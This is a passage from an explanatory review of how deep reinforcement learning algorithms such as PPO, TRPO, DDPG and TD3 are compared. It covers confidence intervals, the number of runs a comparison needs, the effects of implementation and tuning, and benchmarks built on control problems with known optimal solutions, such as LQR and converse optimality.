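They then applied it to nine algorithms that researchers had compared on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks. The developers of eight of the nine had claimed an improvement over at least one of the others. Most of the intervals overlapped heavily, and most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had supposedly improved on. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious. The overlap shows only that the data were not enough to establish the improvements, because, as they point out elsewhere in the paper, failing to detect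 a difference does not prove that none exists.

Henderson and colleagues published bootstrap intervals for the half cheetah that show why overlap needs care. ACKTR is a relative of TRPO.

| Algorithm | Mean return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 | 3,664 to 6,574 |
| ACKTR | 3,888 | 2,288 to 5,131 |
| PPO | 3,043 | 1,920 to 4,165 |
| TRPO | 1,255 | 999 to 1,464 |

TRPO is clearly last. The intervals for DDPG and PPO overlap, but the two means are unlikely to be wrong in opposite directions at once, so the proper check is an interval for their difference. DDPG's mean is 1,994 higher than PPO's, and combining the two widths in the usual way gives an interval for the difference of about 160 to 3,830, which just excludes zero. Each algorithm had only five runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, and DDPG's lead remains doubtful.

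All these intervals describe uncertainty about an average, so they shrink as runs accumulate and don't show how bad a single run might be. To show that, Agarwal and colleagues offered the *performance profile*, a graph of the share of runs that exceed each possible score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) recommended *tolerance intervals*, which estimate the range that holds a chosen share of all possible runs and are wider when there are few runs. Tanaka and Mahmood consider both harder to read than their own measure, but acknowledge that theirs becomes less accurate with few runs. The lowest of five runs has only about a 23% chance of falling below the true 5th percentile, so five runs usually make an algorithm look more consistent than it is.

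Using the same seeds for every algorithm makes a result easier to repeat exactly, but it doesn't show whether other seeds would give the same winner. Agarwal and colleagues add that a fixed set of seeds may favour one algorithm by chance, and that some graphics processor calculations vary even with the same seed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To find out how many runs are enough, Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on fourteen tasks, about 334,000 times for each pair of algorithm and task, and treated these results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 smaller studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pair, by drawing runs at random from the collection. For each simulated study, they computed bootstrap intervals for the algorithms' average scores and checked whether the intervals contained the true values.

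A set of 95% intervals should fail in 5% of studies, but in small studies the intervals failed more often when every task counted equally. The researchers concluded that these intervals require at least 100 runs of each algorithm on each task, although their graph's caption gives the minimum as 50. They also tried weighting the tasks to prevent an algorithm from ranking first merely because the choice of tasks suits it. With these weights, the intervals were trustworthy from about 10 runs but too wide to be useful, and finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more.

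This study used a strict standard, counting a simulated study as a success only if the intervals for all eight algorithms were correct at the same time. A researcher who wants to know whether one algorithm beats another needs less than that. The tasks are also much simpler than the ant, and include a cart and pole, an underpowered car that has to climb a hill, and small grids and chains of states. The figure of 100 may therefore not carry over to running bodies, where the number needed depends on how widely the runs vary compared with the gap between the algorithms.

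The study was feasible because the tasks are simple. Chang and colleagues measured 45 hours for a million steps of TD-MPC2 training on the half cheetah, so 100 runs would take about six months on the same hardware. Jordan and colleagues argue that score comparisons can't be the only evidence for an algorithm, and that researchers should also run experiments on how it works. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from one 2022 conference, 91% relied at least partly on such comparisons.

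Large differences between algorithms take fewer runs to detect. Jordan and colleagues found that algorithms with well-separated scores were easier to rank than similar ones, and that adding tasks reduced the uncertainty of the overall average. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern on Atari games when they artificially raised an algorithm's scores. Using the median, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% increase and 100 runs to detect a 10% increase. They needed fewer runs in both cases when they used the interquartile mean.

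Henderson and colleagues suggested using a *power analysis*, which estimates how many runs give a good chance of detecting a difference of a certain size. The figures in the table are for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 2,000, close to that of the five invented scores, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a t-test at the usual 5% level.

| True difference in mean return | Runs needed per algorithm |
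|---|---|
| 500 | about 250 |
| 1,000 | 64 |
| 2,000 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 6 |

Halving the difference between two algorithms' scores roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to confirm it. These figures are rough because real scores are often not normally distributed. On half cheetah, TD3 scored almost 9,000 more than PPO in the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, and a handful of runs would be enough to confirm that gap. Raffin and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times on the same task, and DDPG scored 729 more than SAC. With the same standard deviation, confirming that lead would take about 120 runs of each algorithm.

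More runs reduce only the part of a difference that comes from chance. Henderson and colleagues also found that the choice of network and codebase can greatly affect scores, and these effects remain no matter how many seeds a researcher tries.

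## Whether gains come from the algorithm or from its implementation and tuning

With enough runs, a researcher can establish that one program scores higher than another. But anyone writing a program to train a half cheetah also has to choose the size of the networks, the learning rate, the scale of the rewards and dozens of smaller details, and any of these choices, rather than the algorithm, could be the reason for the higher score.

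Researchers usually separate such causes with an *ablation*, in which they change one component, hold the rest fixed, train again and attribute the difference in score to that component. This works well only if the components don't affect each other. If a larger network needs a smaller learning rate, an ablation that enlarges the network but keeps the old learning rate partly measures the mismatch between them.

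### Networks, reward scales and codebases

Henderson and colleagues varied such details on the half cheetah and the hopper, with five runs of two million steps for each setting. In the table below, only the size of the policy network changes. "64, 64" means two hidden layers of 64 units each. Both implementations come from OpenAI Baselines, a public collection.

| Algorithm and task | 64, 64 | 100, 50, 25 | 400, 300 |
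|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, half cheetah | 2,201 | 1,314 | −1,180 |
| DDPG, half cheetah | 4,198 | 5,600 | 5,579 |
| PPO, hopper | 2,790 | 2,592 | 61 |
| DDPG, hopper | 1,632 | 2,142 | 1,419 |

The largest network severely hurt PPO's performance on both the half cheetah and the hopper, but raised DDPG's score on the half cheetah. On the hopper, PPO scored 1,158 higher than DDPG with the smallest network but 1,358 lower with the largest. Giving both algorithms the same network therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the choice of network can determine which one scores higher.

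PPO may still work well with large networks under other settings. Each update changed the policy about 34 times as much with the largest network as with the smallest, by a standard measure of the distance between two policies. Henderson and colleagues suggested that a different learning rate or clipping limit might compensate for this.

The activation function, which each unit in a network applies to its input, had a smaller effect. Tanh squashes its input to between −1 and 1, while ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero. Switching the policy network from tanh to ReLU raised PPO's half cheetah score from 2,201 to 2,971 but lowered DDPG's from 5,325 to 4,198.

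The reward scale is another such setting. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the values the critic has to learn. Some earlier papers multiplied DDPG's rewards by 0.1. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG could fail to learn the half cheetah task when the factor was below 0.01, and that the effect of scaling varied between tasks. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, got much higher half cheetah returns without scaling the rewards, although two earlier papers had reported 0.1 as the best factor.

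An ablation can easily change two things at once. For example, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO with batches of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 steps, and the largest batch did best. But every run lasted 5,000 updates, so the runs with the largest batch used 125 million steps of experience and those with the smallest used 5 million. The researchers acknowledged that the extra experience could explain the advantage.

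Different implementations of the same algorithm can also give different scores. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO and three of DDPG, using the same hyperparameters for all three implementations of each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Codebase | Half cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original authors' code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| TRPO | rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |
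| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 | 1,632 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 2,771 | 593 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 | 749 |

The OpenAI Baselines version of TRPO was the worst of the three implementations on the half cheetah and the best on the hopper, so no implementation was best on both tasks. The choice of implementation can also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. On the half cheetah, DDPG beats TRPO by about 4,000 when both come from OpenAI Baselines, but TRPO is slightly ahead when the original TRPO code is compared with rllab's DDPG.

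Published baselines reflect these differences. The 2016 paper that introduced the Q-Prop algorithm reported a best average return of 7,490 for DDPG on the half cheetah. Islam and colleagues tuned DDPG themselves and reached only 4,461. A new algorithm with a return of 6,000 would look worse than DDPG by the first figure and much better by the second.

### The additions to PPO

PPO's reputation rests partly on outperforming TRPO in the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the standard PPO code with that paper and found nine additions in the code that the 2017 paper barely described or left out. The TRPO code used for comparison did not have these additions.

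| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Restricts how far an update moves each value estimate |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum |
| Orthogonal initialisation | Sets the starting weights by a special rule, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning-rate decay | Makes updates smaller as training goes on |
| Reward clipping | Caps rewards, usually at ±5 or ±10 |
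| Observation normalisation | Gives each observation a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 |
| Observation clipping | Caps observations, usually at ±10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses tanh between the layers of both networks |
| Gradient clipping | Caps the overall size of the gradient at 0.5 |

None of these depends on PPO's central idea, the 20% clipping limit on changes in an action's probability. Most of them would work equally well with TRPO.

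Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 versions of PPO that result from turning value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay on or off. They trained every version on the walker and the humanoid with five seeds and chose the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay each had a large effect, and the highest returns required all three.

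They then crossed the additions with the two update rules, training at least 80 policies for each combination.

| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the additions and TRPO without them. On the walker, PPO scores 501 higher. How much of that lead comes from the additions depends on the order of the changes. Switching TRPO to PPO's update rule first lowers the score by 56, and the additions then raise it by 557. If the additions come first, they raise the score by 259, and switching the update rule then raises it by another 242.

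| Task | PPO's lead | Gain from adding the extras to PPO | Gain from adding the extras to TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 501 | 557 | 259 |
| Hopper | 470 | 371 | 423 |
| Humanoid | 220 | 132 | 444 |

The additions account for more than half of PPO's lead on every task, whether they are counted before or after the update rule. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that the additions produce most of the lead. The wide range of the estimates also shows that the additions and the update rule interact, so no single percentage is correct.

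The tuning was not quite equal. PPO used the standard set of additions, while for TRPO the researchers searched for the best combination of additions and let the limit on policy changes vary during training. This may have contributed to TRPO's lead on the humanoid. The humanoid scores are also low. With a survival bonus of 5 per step, a return of 806 corresponds to roughly 160 steps, or less than three seconds, before a fall. The experiment did not include the half cheetah or the ant.

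The same paper tested PPO without its clipping rule but with a tuned set of additions. This version scored 2,867 on the walker, 2,371 on the hopper and 831 on the humanoid. It beat PPO with clipping and no additions on all three tasks, and came close to full PPO on the hopper and the humanoid.

Engstrom and colleagues explain why clipping might matter less than commonly thought. Each update starts from the current policy, so no probability has changed yet and clipping has no effect on the first gradient step. It takes effect only once a probability has changed by more than the set limit, and even then it doesn't push the probability back. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the learning rate. On the humanoid task, some probabilities regularly changed by more than the limit.

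The settings they found for the unclipped version fit this explanation. Its policy learning rates were five to eight times smaller than those of full PPO, which would keep updates small without clipping. But in the 2017 paper, the version with no restraint on its updates failed worst on the half cheetah. Engstrom and colleagues did not run that task, so their result doesn't show that PPO works without clipping on it.

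The source of the gains matters mainly to researchers who want to know which idea to build on. Someone who only wants a good walker policy can use the complete PPO program, which scored highest on that task, without knowing which part of it was responsible.

### A study that found TRPO ahead

Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, reported a result less favourable to PPO. Their algorithm, MDPO, replaces TRPO's strict limit on moving away from the old policy with a penalty. They ran MDPO, TRPO and PPO both in a minimal form and with additions similar to Engstrom and colleagues'. The version with additions also used the advantage formula from the paper that introduced the ant. Each score below is the mean of five runs of 10 million steps.

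| Task | TRPO, minimal | PPO, minimal | TRPO, with additions | PPO, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,382 | 1,281 | 1,979 | 2,051 |
| Walker | 2,454 | 424 | 4,473 | 1,490 |
| Half cheetah | 1,726 | 617 | 3,751 | 2,041 |
| Ant | 1,716 | −40 | 4,682 | 59 |
| Humanoid | 449 | 448 | 4,414 | 529 |

Tomar and colleagues concluded that TRPO consistently outperforms PPO, but in their results PPO was slightly ahead on the hopper with the additions, and the minimal versions tied on the humanoid. On the half cheetah, the additions more than doubled TRPO's score and more than tripled PPO's. Giving them only to PPO would have put it ahead of TRPO, 2,041 to 1,726.

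PPO did so badly here that its settings are a likely cause. Its return of 59 on the ant is far below the roughly 1,000 an ant gets for standing still, and its 1,490 on the walker is less than half of what Engstrom and colleagues got. According to Tomar and colleagues, PPO's returns on some tasks rose for about a million steps and then fell. On the ant, PPO and TRPO were both near 1,000 at that point, and only TRPO kept improving. The PPO settings came from the 2017 paper, whose runs lasted one million steps. The results are good evidence that those settings can fail in longer training, but weaker evidence that TRPO has the better update rule.

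When PPO and TRPO used the same additions, Engstrom and colleagues found PPO slightly ahead on two tasks and TRPO ahead on one, but Tomar and colleagues found TRPO far ahead on most. Neither study supports the common belief that PPO's update rule is clearly better than TRPO's.

### Fifty choices and 250,000 policies

Both studies examined only a handful of choices. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) examined more than 50 choices in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They trained over 250,000 policies on the hopper, walker, half cheetah, ant and humanoid, using algorithms that, like PPO, learn only from fresh experience. The study appeared at a conference in 2021 as *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*

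Andrychowicz and colleagues sorted 50 implementation and tuning choices into eight groups whose members they expected to interact. In each experiment, they drew random values for one group and the learning rate, and kept everything else at settings that already worked. Simple ablations, which vary one choice at a time, can mislead because the best learning rate depends on other choices, such as the batch size. Varying all 50 choices at random also fails, because almost every combination contains at least one value that can prevent learning.

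They judged each value, such as a particular activation function, by the 95th percentile of the scores from all the combinations that included it. This is roughly the best score a researcher could expect from 20 random combinations with that value.

The choices with the largest effects were often ones that papers seldom mention:

- **The initial policy.** Training went faster when the first actions were small and almost independent of the observation. Making the weights in the policy's last layer smaller raised the humanoid's score by 66%.
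- **Observation normalisation.** It was crucial on every task except the hopper.
- **The discount factor.** Performance depended heavily on it, and 0.99 did reasonably well everywhere.
- **The learning rate.** This also had a very strong effect, although the common default of 0.0003 worked well on all five tasks.

Other effects depended on the simulated body. Normalising the value estimates was crucial on the half cheetah and the humanoid but clearly hurt the walker. Passing actions through a tanh function, instead of clipping them to the allowed range, improved the half cheetah's score by 30%. Tests on the half cheetah alone would have supported both changes and missed the harm to the walker.

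Some results conflict with earlier ones. Value clipping, a standard addition to PPO, lowered performance at every threshold. Learning-rate decay, which Engstrom and colleagues found necessary for the best PPO results, brought only small gains except on the ant, where it added 15%. Tanh was the best activation function and ReLU the worst, whereas Henderson and colleagues usually got the best results from ReLU or a close variant. Handling time limits correctly made no visible difference, probably because 1,000 steps is a long limit. Such disagreements are to be expected if the effect of each choice depends on the others, and they are a reason not to treat any single list of best settings as final.

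The update rule mattered as well. PPO's rule did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the half cheetah, while rules that did nothing to keep the new policy close to the old one did worse on every task. This is hard to reconcile with Engstrom and colleagues' success without clipping, although they also searched for a combination of additions to suit the unclipped version. Andrychowicz and colleagues didn't include TRPO in their comparison, so their study doesn't settle whether it is better or worse than PPO.

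### Tuning and the choice of tasks

The largest recent study of tuning covers *learning from fixed data*, in which the algorithm learns from a recording of another policy's observations, actions and rewards and never tries out actions during training. The simulator is used only to score the finished policy. Kallinteris's recordings of the ant, half cheetah and inverted pendulum are such datasets. Some algorithms imitate the recorded actions. Others use the rewards to work out which recorded actions were better, so they may surpass the policy that produced the data.

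Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Half the datasets come from Atari games and half from simulated bodies, robot hands and mazes. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they tried about 200 combinations of hyperparameters. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the policy that produced the data gets 1.

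The algorithm BCQ ranked above another, IQL, across 49 datasets when both ran with their original code and recommended settings. After tuning, IQL ranked above BCQ by both interquartile mean and average shortfall from a score of 1. The tuned versions also ran on different code, so tuning alone may not explain the reversal.

Other results from the study isolate the effect of tuning better. In 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds. Omi and colleagues conclude that extra seeds can't make up for a poor hyperparameter search. On the simulated bodies and other continuous-control tasks, 25 to 50 search trials produced most of the improvement in score, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle.

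The choice of tasks mattered too. ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions, ranked first overall across the 57 continuous-control datasets. Omi and colleagues then drew thousands of random subsets of these datasets. A different algorithm came first by both measures in about 25% of the subsets with 10 datasets and about 15% of those with 20. They searched the subsets and found one with 10 datasets that ranked DT first and one with 12 that ranked BCQ first. An author who tried several sets of tasks and reported only the most favourable could therefore make any of these algorithms look best. The five main Gym tasks are an even smaller set, though these percentages may not carry over to algorithms that collect their own experience.

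Twenty-eight of the datasets come from Gym's MuJoCo tasks. The table shows some of their scores, each averaged over the best quarter of the hyperparameter settings. "Simple", "medium" and "expert" refer to how long the policy that produced the data had trained. Filtered cloning imitates only the episodes with the highest returns.

| Dataset | Filtered cloning | ACT | BCQ | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
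| Ant, simple | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Ant, expert | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Half cheetah, simple | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Half cheetah, medium | 1.14 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Half cheetah, expert | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Inverted pendulum, medium | 1.69 | 1.50 | 11.13 | 11.13 |

On several of these datasets, the four algorithms scored almost the same. Across all 28 datasets, seven of the ten algorithms had interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035, so a ranking among them is not very informative. IQL had the highest interquartile mean, while ACT had the smallest average shortfall. On the expert data for the inverted pendulum, even plain imitation scored 1.00.

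The medium pendulum data separate the algorithms far more clearly. The recorded policy had trained for only 10,000 steps and balanced the pole poorly. BCQ and IQL, which learn from the rewards, scored 11 times as much as that policy, with no variation. This suggests they kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps. The two imitation algorithms scored close to the policy they copied. An easy task can still show a difference between algorithms if the data make it hard enough.

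### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison gives every algorithm the same tuning budget, including the older baselines. The simplest way is to give each one the same number of tuning trials, the same rule for choosing the best settings, and new seeds for the final scores. This still favours algorithms with few sensitive settings. That bias is reasonable if the question is which algorithm does best after, say, 50 trials, but the comparison doesn't show which would do best after unlimited tuning.

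The time that tuning takes is a serious obstacle. At the speed that Chang and colleagues measured, 50 trials of TD-MPC2 on the half cheetah would take about three months, even with one seed each. A faster option is to tune on some tasks and keep the settings for others. Omi and colleagues took the median value of each setting among the best trials on one group of tasks and applied it to 25 other tasks. The interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70, compared with 0.93 after full tuning.

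Shared code removes many accidental differences between algorithms, because they all use the same initialisation, normalisation and evaluation. But a faulty reimplementation can make an old algorithm look weak. Andrychowicz and colleagues checked for this by setting every choice in their program to match OpenAI's PPO code and confirming that it gave scores similar to those in the 2017 paper. When an algorithm called CQL scored only 0.04 on the half cheetah's expert data, Omi and colleagues ran the original CQL code on the same collection of tasks. The results were comparable overall, so a simple coding error is unlikely to explain the low scores.

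Readers can judge the tuning only if the paper reports it. Henderson and colleagues ask for all hyperparameters, implementation details and evaluation methods, for the baselines as well as the new algorithm. Omi and colleagues also ask for the range of values searched, the number of trials and the rule for choosing the final values. They advise against copying scores from earlier papers unless details such as the task version and evaluation procedure match. Lyu and colleagues copied most of the scores for the algorithms they compared with DR.Q, so part of any gap may come from differences in how much each algorithm was tuned.

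## What problems with known answers and tests of mechanism add

Even with equal tuning and hundreds of runs, a comparison on the half cheetah shows only which algorithm scored higher. Nobody knows the best possible return on the half cheetah or the ant, so TD7's half cheetah return of more than 17,000 could be close to the limit or only half of it. Mania and colleagues list this lack of a known maximum among the main shortcomings of the MuJoCo tasks.

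Without a known optimum, researchers can only score algorithms against each other. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) proposes scoring each run by the share of other algorithms' runs that it beats. A run that beats 90% of them gets 0.9, however good or bad the others were. Measuring how far a run falls short of the best possible result requires a problem whose best policy is known.

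### The linear-quadratic regulator

Control engineers have studied one such problem in great detail, the *linear-quadratic regulator* or LQR. Its dynamics are linear and its cost is quadratic:

- xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + eₜ
- cost per step = xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ

Here x is the state, u is the control and e is random noise. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the control affects it. Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort. The aim is to keep the total penalty low.

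When A and B are known, a computer can find the best controller almost instantly. Recht gives the solution for a task that continues indefinitely, which is u = −Kx with fixed weights K:

- K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA
- M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

The second line is the *Riccati equation*. One way to solve it is to start with M = Q and recompute the right-hand side until M stops changing. Without noise, xᵀMx is then the lowest total cost that any controller can achieve from state x. Noise raises the cost but doesn't change the best controller.

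### A pole near upright

Balancing a pole is approximately an LQR problem. For a weight on a light rod of length l, mounted on a cart with acceleration u, the tilt θ obeys

θ̈ = (g/l) sin θ − (u/l) cos θ ≈ (g/l)θ − u/l

The approximation replaces sin θ with θ and cos θ with 1. At 0.2 radians, where the Gym task ends, these replacements are wrong by only about 1% and 2%.

Take a rod one metre long, round g to 10 and use steps of 0.04 seconds. With ω as the angular velocity, each step changes the state as follows:

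- next θ = θ + 0.04ω
- next ω = ω + 0.4θ − 0.04u

Suppose each step costs 100θ² + u², so that a tilt of 0.1 radians costs as much as accelerating the cart at 1 metre per second squared. The Riccati equation then gives the controller

u = 22.4θ + 6.6ω

If the pole starts at rest with a tilt of 0.01 radians, this controller reduces the tilt to about 0.0008 within a second. With no control, the tilt would grow to about 0.1. The controller's total cost is 0.27, the lowest possible in this linear model. A controller with weights of 40 and 10 straightens the pole sooner but uses more effort, and its total cost is about a third higher. The Gym task also requires keeping the cart on its track, so a controller for it needs four weights instead of two.

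The inverted pendulum is the only one of the three tasks with a known maximum return, 1,000. A perfect score shows that an algorithm found, by trial and error, a rule that an engineer could calculate from the equations. It doesn't show that the rule is the best by the LQR standard, because the Gym reward ignores effort and small tilts. Both controllers above would earn the full reward for every step the pole stays up. A perfect score also doesn't show how the rule handles large tilts, where the linear approximation fails. A low score is more informative, since Recht argues that if a complicated method fails on a simple problem, that indicates a flaw in the method.

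### Learning without the equations

LQR becomes a learning problem when the algorithm doesn't know A and B. Recht tested several methods on the task of pushing a unit mass to a target, with training episodes of 10 steps. *Nominal control* estimates A and B from the recorded movement and solves the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact. It produced a nearly optimal controller after one episode. A basic policy gradient method, an ancestor of PPO, had only two weights to learn but needed thousands of times as much data. Recht could not get it to converge without adapting the step size and subtracting the average past reward, both common additions.

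A harder problem has three heat sources, each with its own cooler. Each source's temperature is multiplied by 1.01 at every step, and neighbouring sources also heat each other. Without cooling, temperatures can rise by 27% in 10 steps and elevenfold in 100. If one of the 1.01 values is estimated as 0.99, nominal control may give that source too little cooling, because the estimate implies that the source cools by itself. Recht found that nominal control often failed to stabilise the system for this reason. A version that allowed for errors in the estimates was much more reliable.

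Mania and colleagues ran random search on the same problem 100 times. It found nearly optimal controllers but needed orders of magnitude more data than nominal control. They also tried least-squares policy iteration, which estimates future costs much as a critic does. It needed less data than random search to find a stabilising controller, but it had the advantage of starting from a partly stabilising one. In Recht's experiments, the same method did worse than random search, so rankings can depend on the set-up even when the optimum is known.

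Recht's explanation for the advantage of learning a model is that, with d state variables, each step supplies d equations for estimating the dynamics but only one for estimating future cost. He and his collaborators proved that, for the version of the model-based method that allows for estimation errors, the relative gap from the optimal cost shrinks roughly in proportion to √((d + p)/T), where p is the number of controls and T is the number of observations. Four times as much data therefore halves the guaranteed gap.

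These experiments favoured nominal control, which correctly assumed that the dynamics were linear. A researcher who fits a model to the half cheetah doesn't know the right form of the dynamics in advance. The experiments also did not include PPO, SAC or other algorithms that use neural networks.

### Building a problem backwards from its answer

For most nonlinear problems, computing the best policy is too difficult. *Converse optimality* avoids that computation by choosing the answer first and then constructing dynamics for which it is correct. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to systems with random noise.

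For example, suppose a one-dimensional problem has no noise or discounting. The next state is f(s) + a, where s is the current state and a is the action, and each step costs s² + a². The designer wants the lowest total cost from any state s to be 2s².

1. The current state costs s², so the action and all later steps must cost another s².
2. If the system would drift to f, the best action is −2f/3. It costs 4f²/9 and leaves the state at f/3.
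3. From there, the remaining cost is 2(f/3)² = 2f²/9, so the action and all later steps cost 2f²/3.
4. Setting 2f²/3 equal to s² gives f = 1.22s or f = −1.22s.

The designer can use the positive sign in some states and the negative sign in others. The system then moves irregularly, but its lowest cost is still 2s². With more dimensions, the designer replaces the choice of sign with a rotation that varies with the state. The general condition is sᵀ(P − Q)s = f(s)ᵀH(s)f(s), where sᵀPs is the chosen cost apart from a constant for noise, and H accounts for the best action and discounting.

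Ibrahim and colleagues built two families of problems this way. One resembles a jointed arm whose motors lose their effect at some angles, and the other resembles vehicles that respond to commands with a delay. The paper states that each joint angle advances according to its velocity, as in a real arm, but also that a formula like the one above determines the whole movement. In general, these statements cannot both be true. Since the known optimum depends on the formula, the problems are best regarded as abstract systems with some robot-like features.

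They trained five algorithms, including A2C, an older relative of PPO. The table shows how far each algorithm's cost exceeded the optimum, as a multiple of the optimal cost, so a perfect score would be zero.

| Algorithm | Arm, varied starts | Arm, one fixed start | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 |
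| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 |

On the arm with varied starts, an ordinary benchmark would have shown that TD3 did best, but not that its cost was about 60 times the optimum. Even PPO's cost on the vehicle, the best result in the table, was about 17 times the optimum. A follow-up paper, *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless describes that result as near the optimum. The ratios can exaggerate poor control, because a start close to the target has a very low optimal cost. But they give little reason to assume that the best of several standard algorithms is close to optimal.

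Changing only the starting states changed the ranking. TD3 had the lowest average cost on the arm with varied starts, and PPO had the lowest with one fixed start. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that varied starts fill TD3's stored experience with more useful examples, while PPO's small updates suit a narrow range of states. They did not test either explanation separately.

The vehicle results are harder to interpret. The paper first says all the algorithms had the same number of training steps, but later says PPO and A2C had many more on the vehicle. Extra training can't fully explain PPO's lead, since A2C also had it and did badly. The published confidence intervals come from resampling test trials, so they don't necessarily show how much the results would change with retraining.

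A known optimum also helps separate changes in the task from changes in the algorithm. When Ibrahim and colleagues strengthened the motors, the optimal cost fell, but the learned policies did not improve as fast. Stronger motors made the problem easier for a perfect controller but increased the cost of each mistake.

Ouerdane and colleagues also report an earlier experiment on 160 unstable problems with three state variables. Researchers trained PPO with the Adam optimiser on half of the problems and with its variant RAdam on the other half. The variance of the costs relative to the optimum was about 2.6 times as large in one group as in the other. The experiment compared consistency, so it doesn't show which optimiser gives better results on average. The statistical test also assumes normally distributed scores, which reinforcement learning experiments often don't produce.

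### Experiments on why an algorithm works

Knowing how far an algorithm falls short of the optimum doesn't explain why it falls short. In 1995, J. N. Hooker distinguished *competitive testing*, which identifies the best-performing algorithm, from *scientific testing*, which uses controlled experiments to learn how an algorithm works. Jordan and colleagues applied this distinction to reinforcement learning in a 2024 paper. Of the 144 papers they surveyed, 131 compared performance, 73 (51%) included ablations, and only 51 (35%) included experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works.

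As an example, they studied exploration in a small grid with four rooms. One goal is 10 steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, while another is 17 steps away and gives 10. A third of the time, the agent moves as though it had chosen a different action. The researchers added two exploration methods to a simple learning algorithm:

- **A novelty bonus** adds β/√n to the reward, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. With β at 1.5, the bonus falls from 1.5 on the first attempt to 0.15 on the hundredth.
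- **Restarts** begin episodes in states the agent has already reached, choosing rarely visited ones more often.

They tested whether exploration improves the policy everywhere or only along the usual route. The grid is small enough that they could compute the optimal value of every state and compare it with what the learned policy achieved. Over 100 runs of each method, restarts improved the policy across more of the grid than the novelty bonus did. None of the methods came close to the optimal values everywhere. The researchers suspected that this was partly because the size of the learning updates never decreased, but left testing that for another experiment.

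Other tests showed when the bonus fails. If β was too small, the agent kept returning to the nearer goal. At β = 5, it practically ignored the goals until the bonus had faded. Comparing returns at a single β could have made the method look good or bad without revealing either problem.

The running tasks can also be used for scientific tests. Franceschetti and colleagues, for example, traced algorithms' poor scores on the swimmer task to the discount factor, which explained more about the algorithms than ranking them on that task had. Jordan and colleagues still think benchmarks are useful for checking that an idea works outside a controlled experiment. They argue that such a check supports only a weak claim and so needs less statistical precision than a ranking.

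### Stating which problem the code poses

An experiment can test an explanation only if researchers know exactly what problem the algorithm was given. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) argues that papers often leave this unclear. Researchers define an algorithm for a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical problem made up of states, actions, starting states, rewards and rules for moving between states. They then test it on software whose settings may define a different problem.

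Castro's examples come from Atari games. In some games the player has several lives, and a setting determines whether losing one ends the episode. This setting is off by default in two popular software libraries and on in two others. Castro found that changing it could greatly change the score of DQN, a standard algorithm for these games. The choice of games could also change whether DQN or its successor Rainbow ranked higher.

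Castro recommends that papers state how each part of the software corresponds to the mathematical problem. They should also report the length of training and the discount factors, which for the half cheetah are usually about 0.99 in training and 1 in evaluation. A full description would also include whether the code treats the 1,000-step limit as a termination. He also recommends tuning on one set of tasks, evaluating on another, and analysing each task separately instead of relying on averages.

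### What solvable problems leave out

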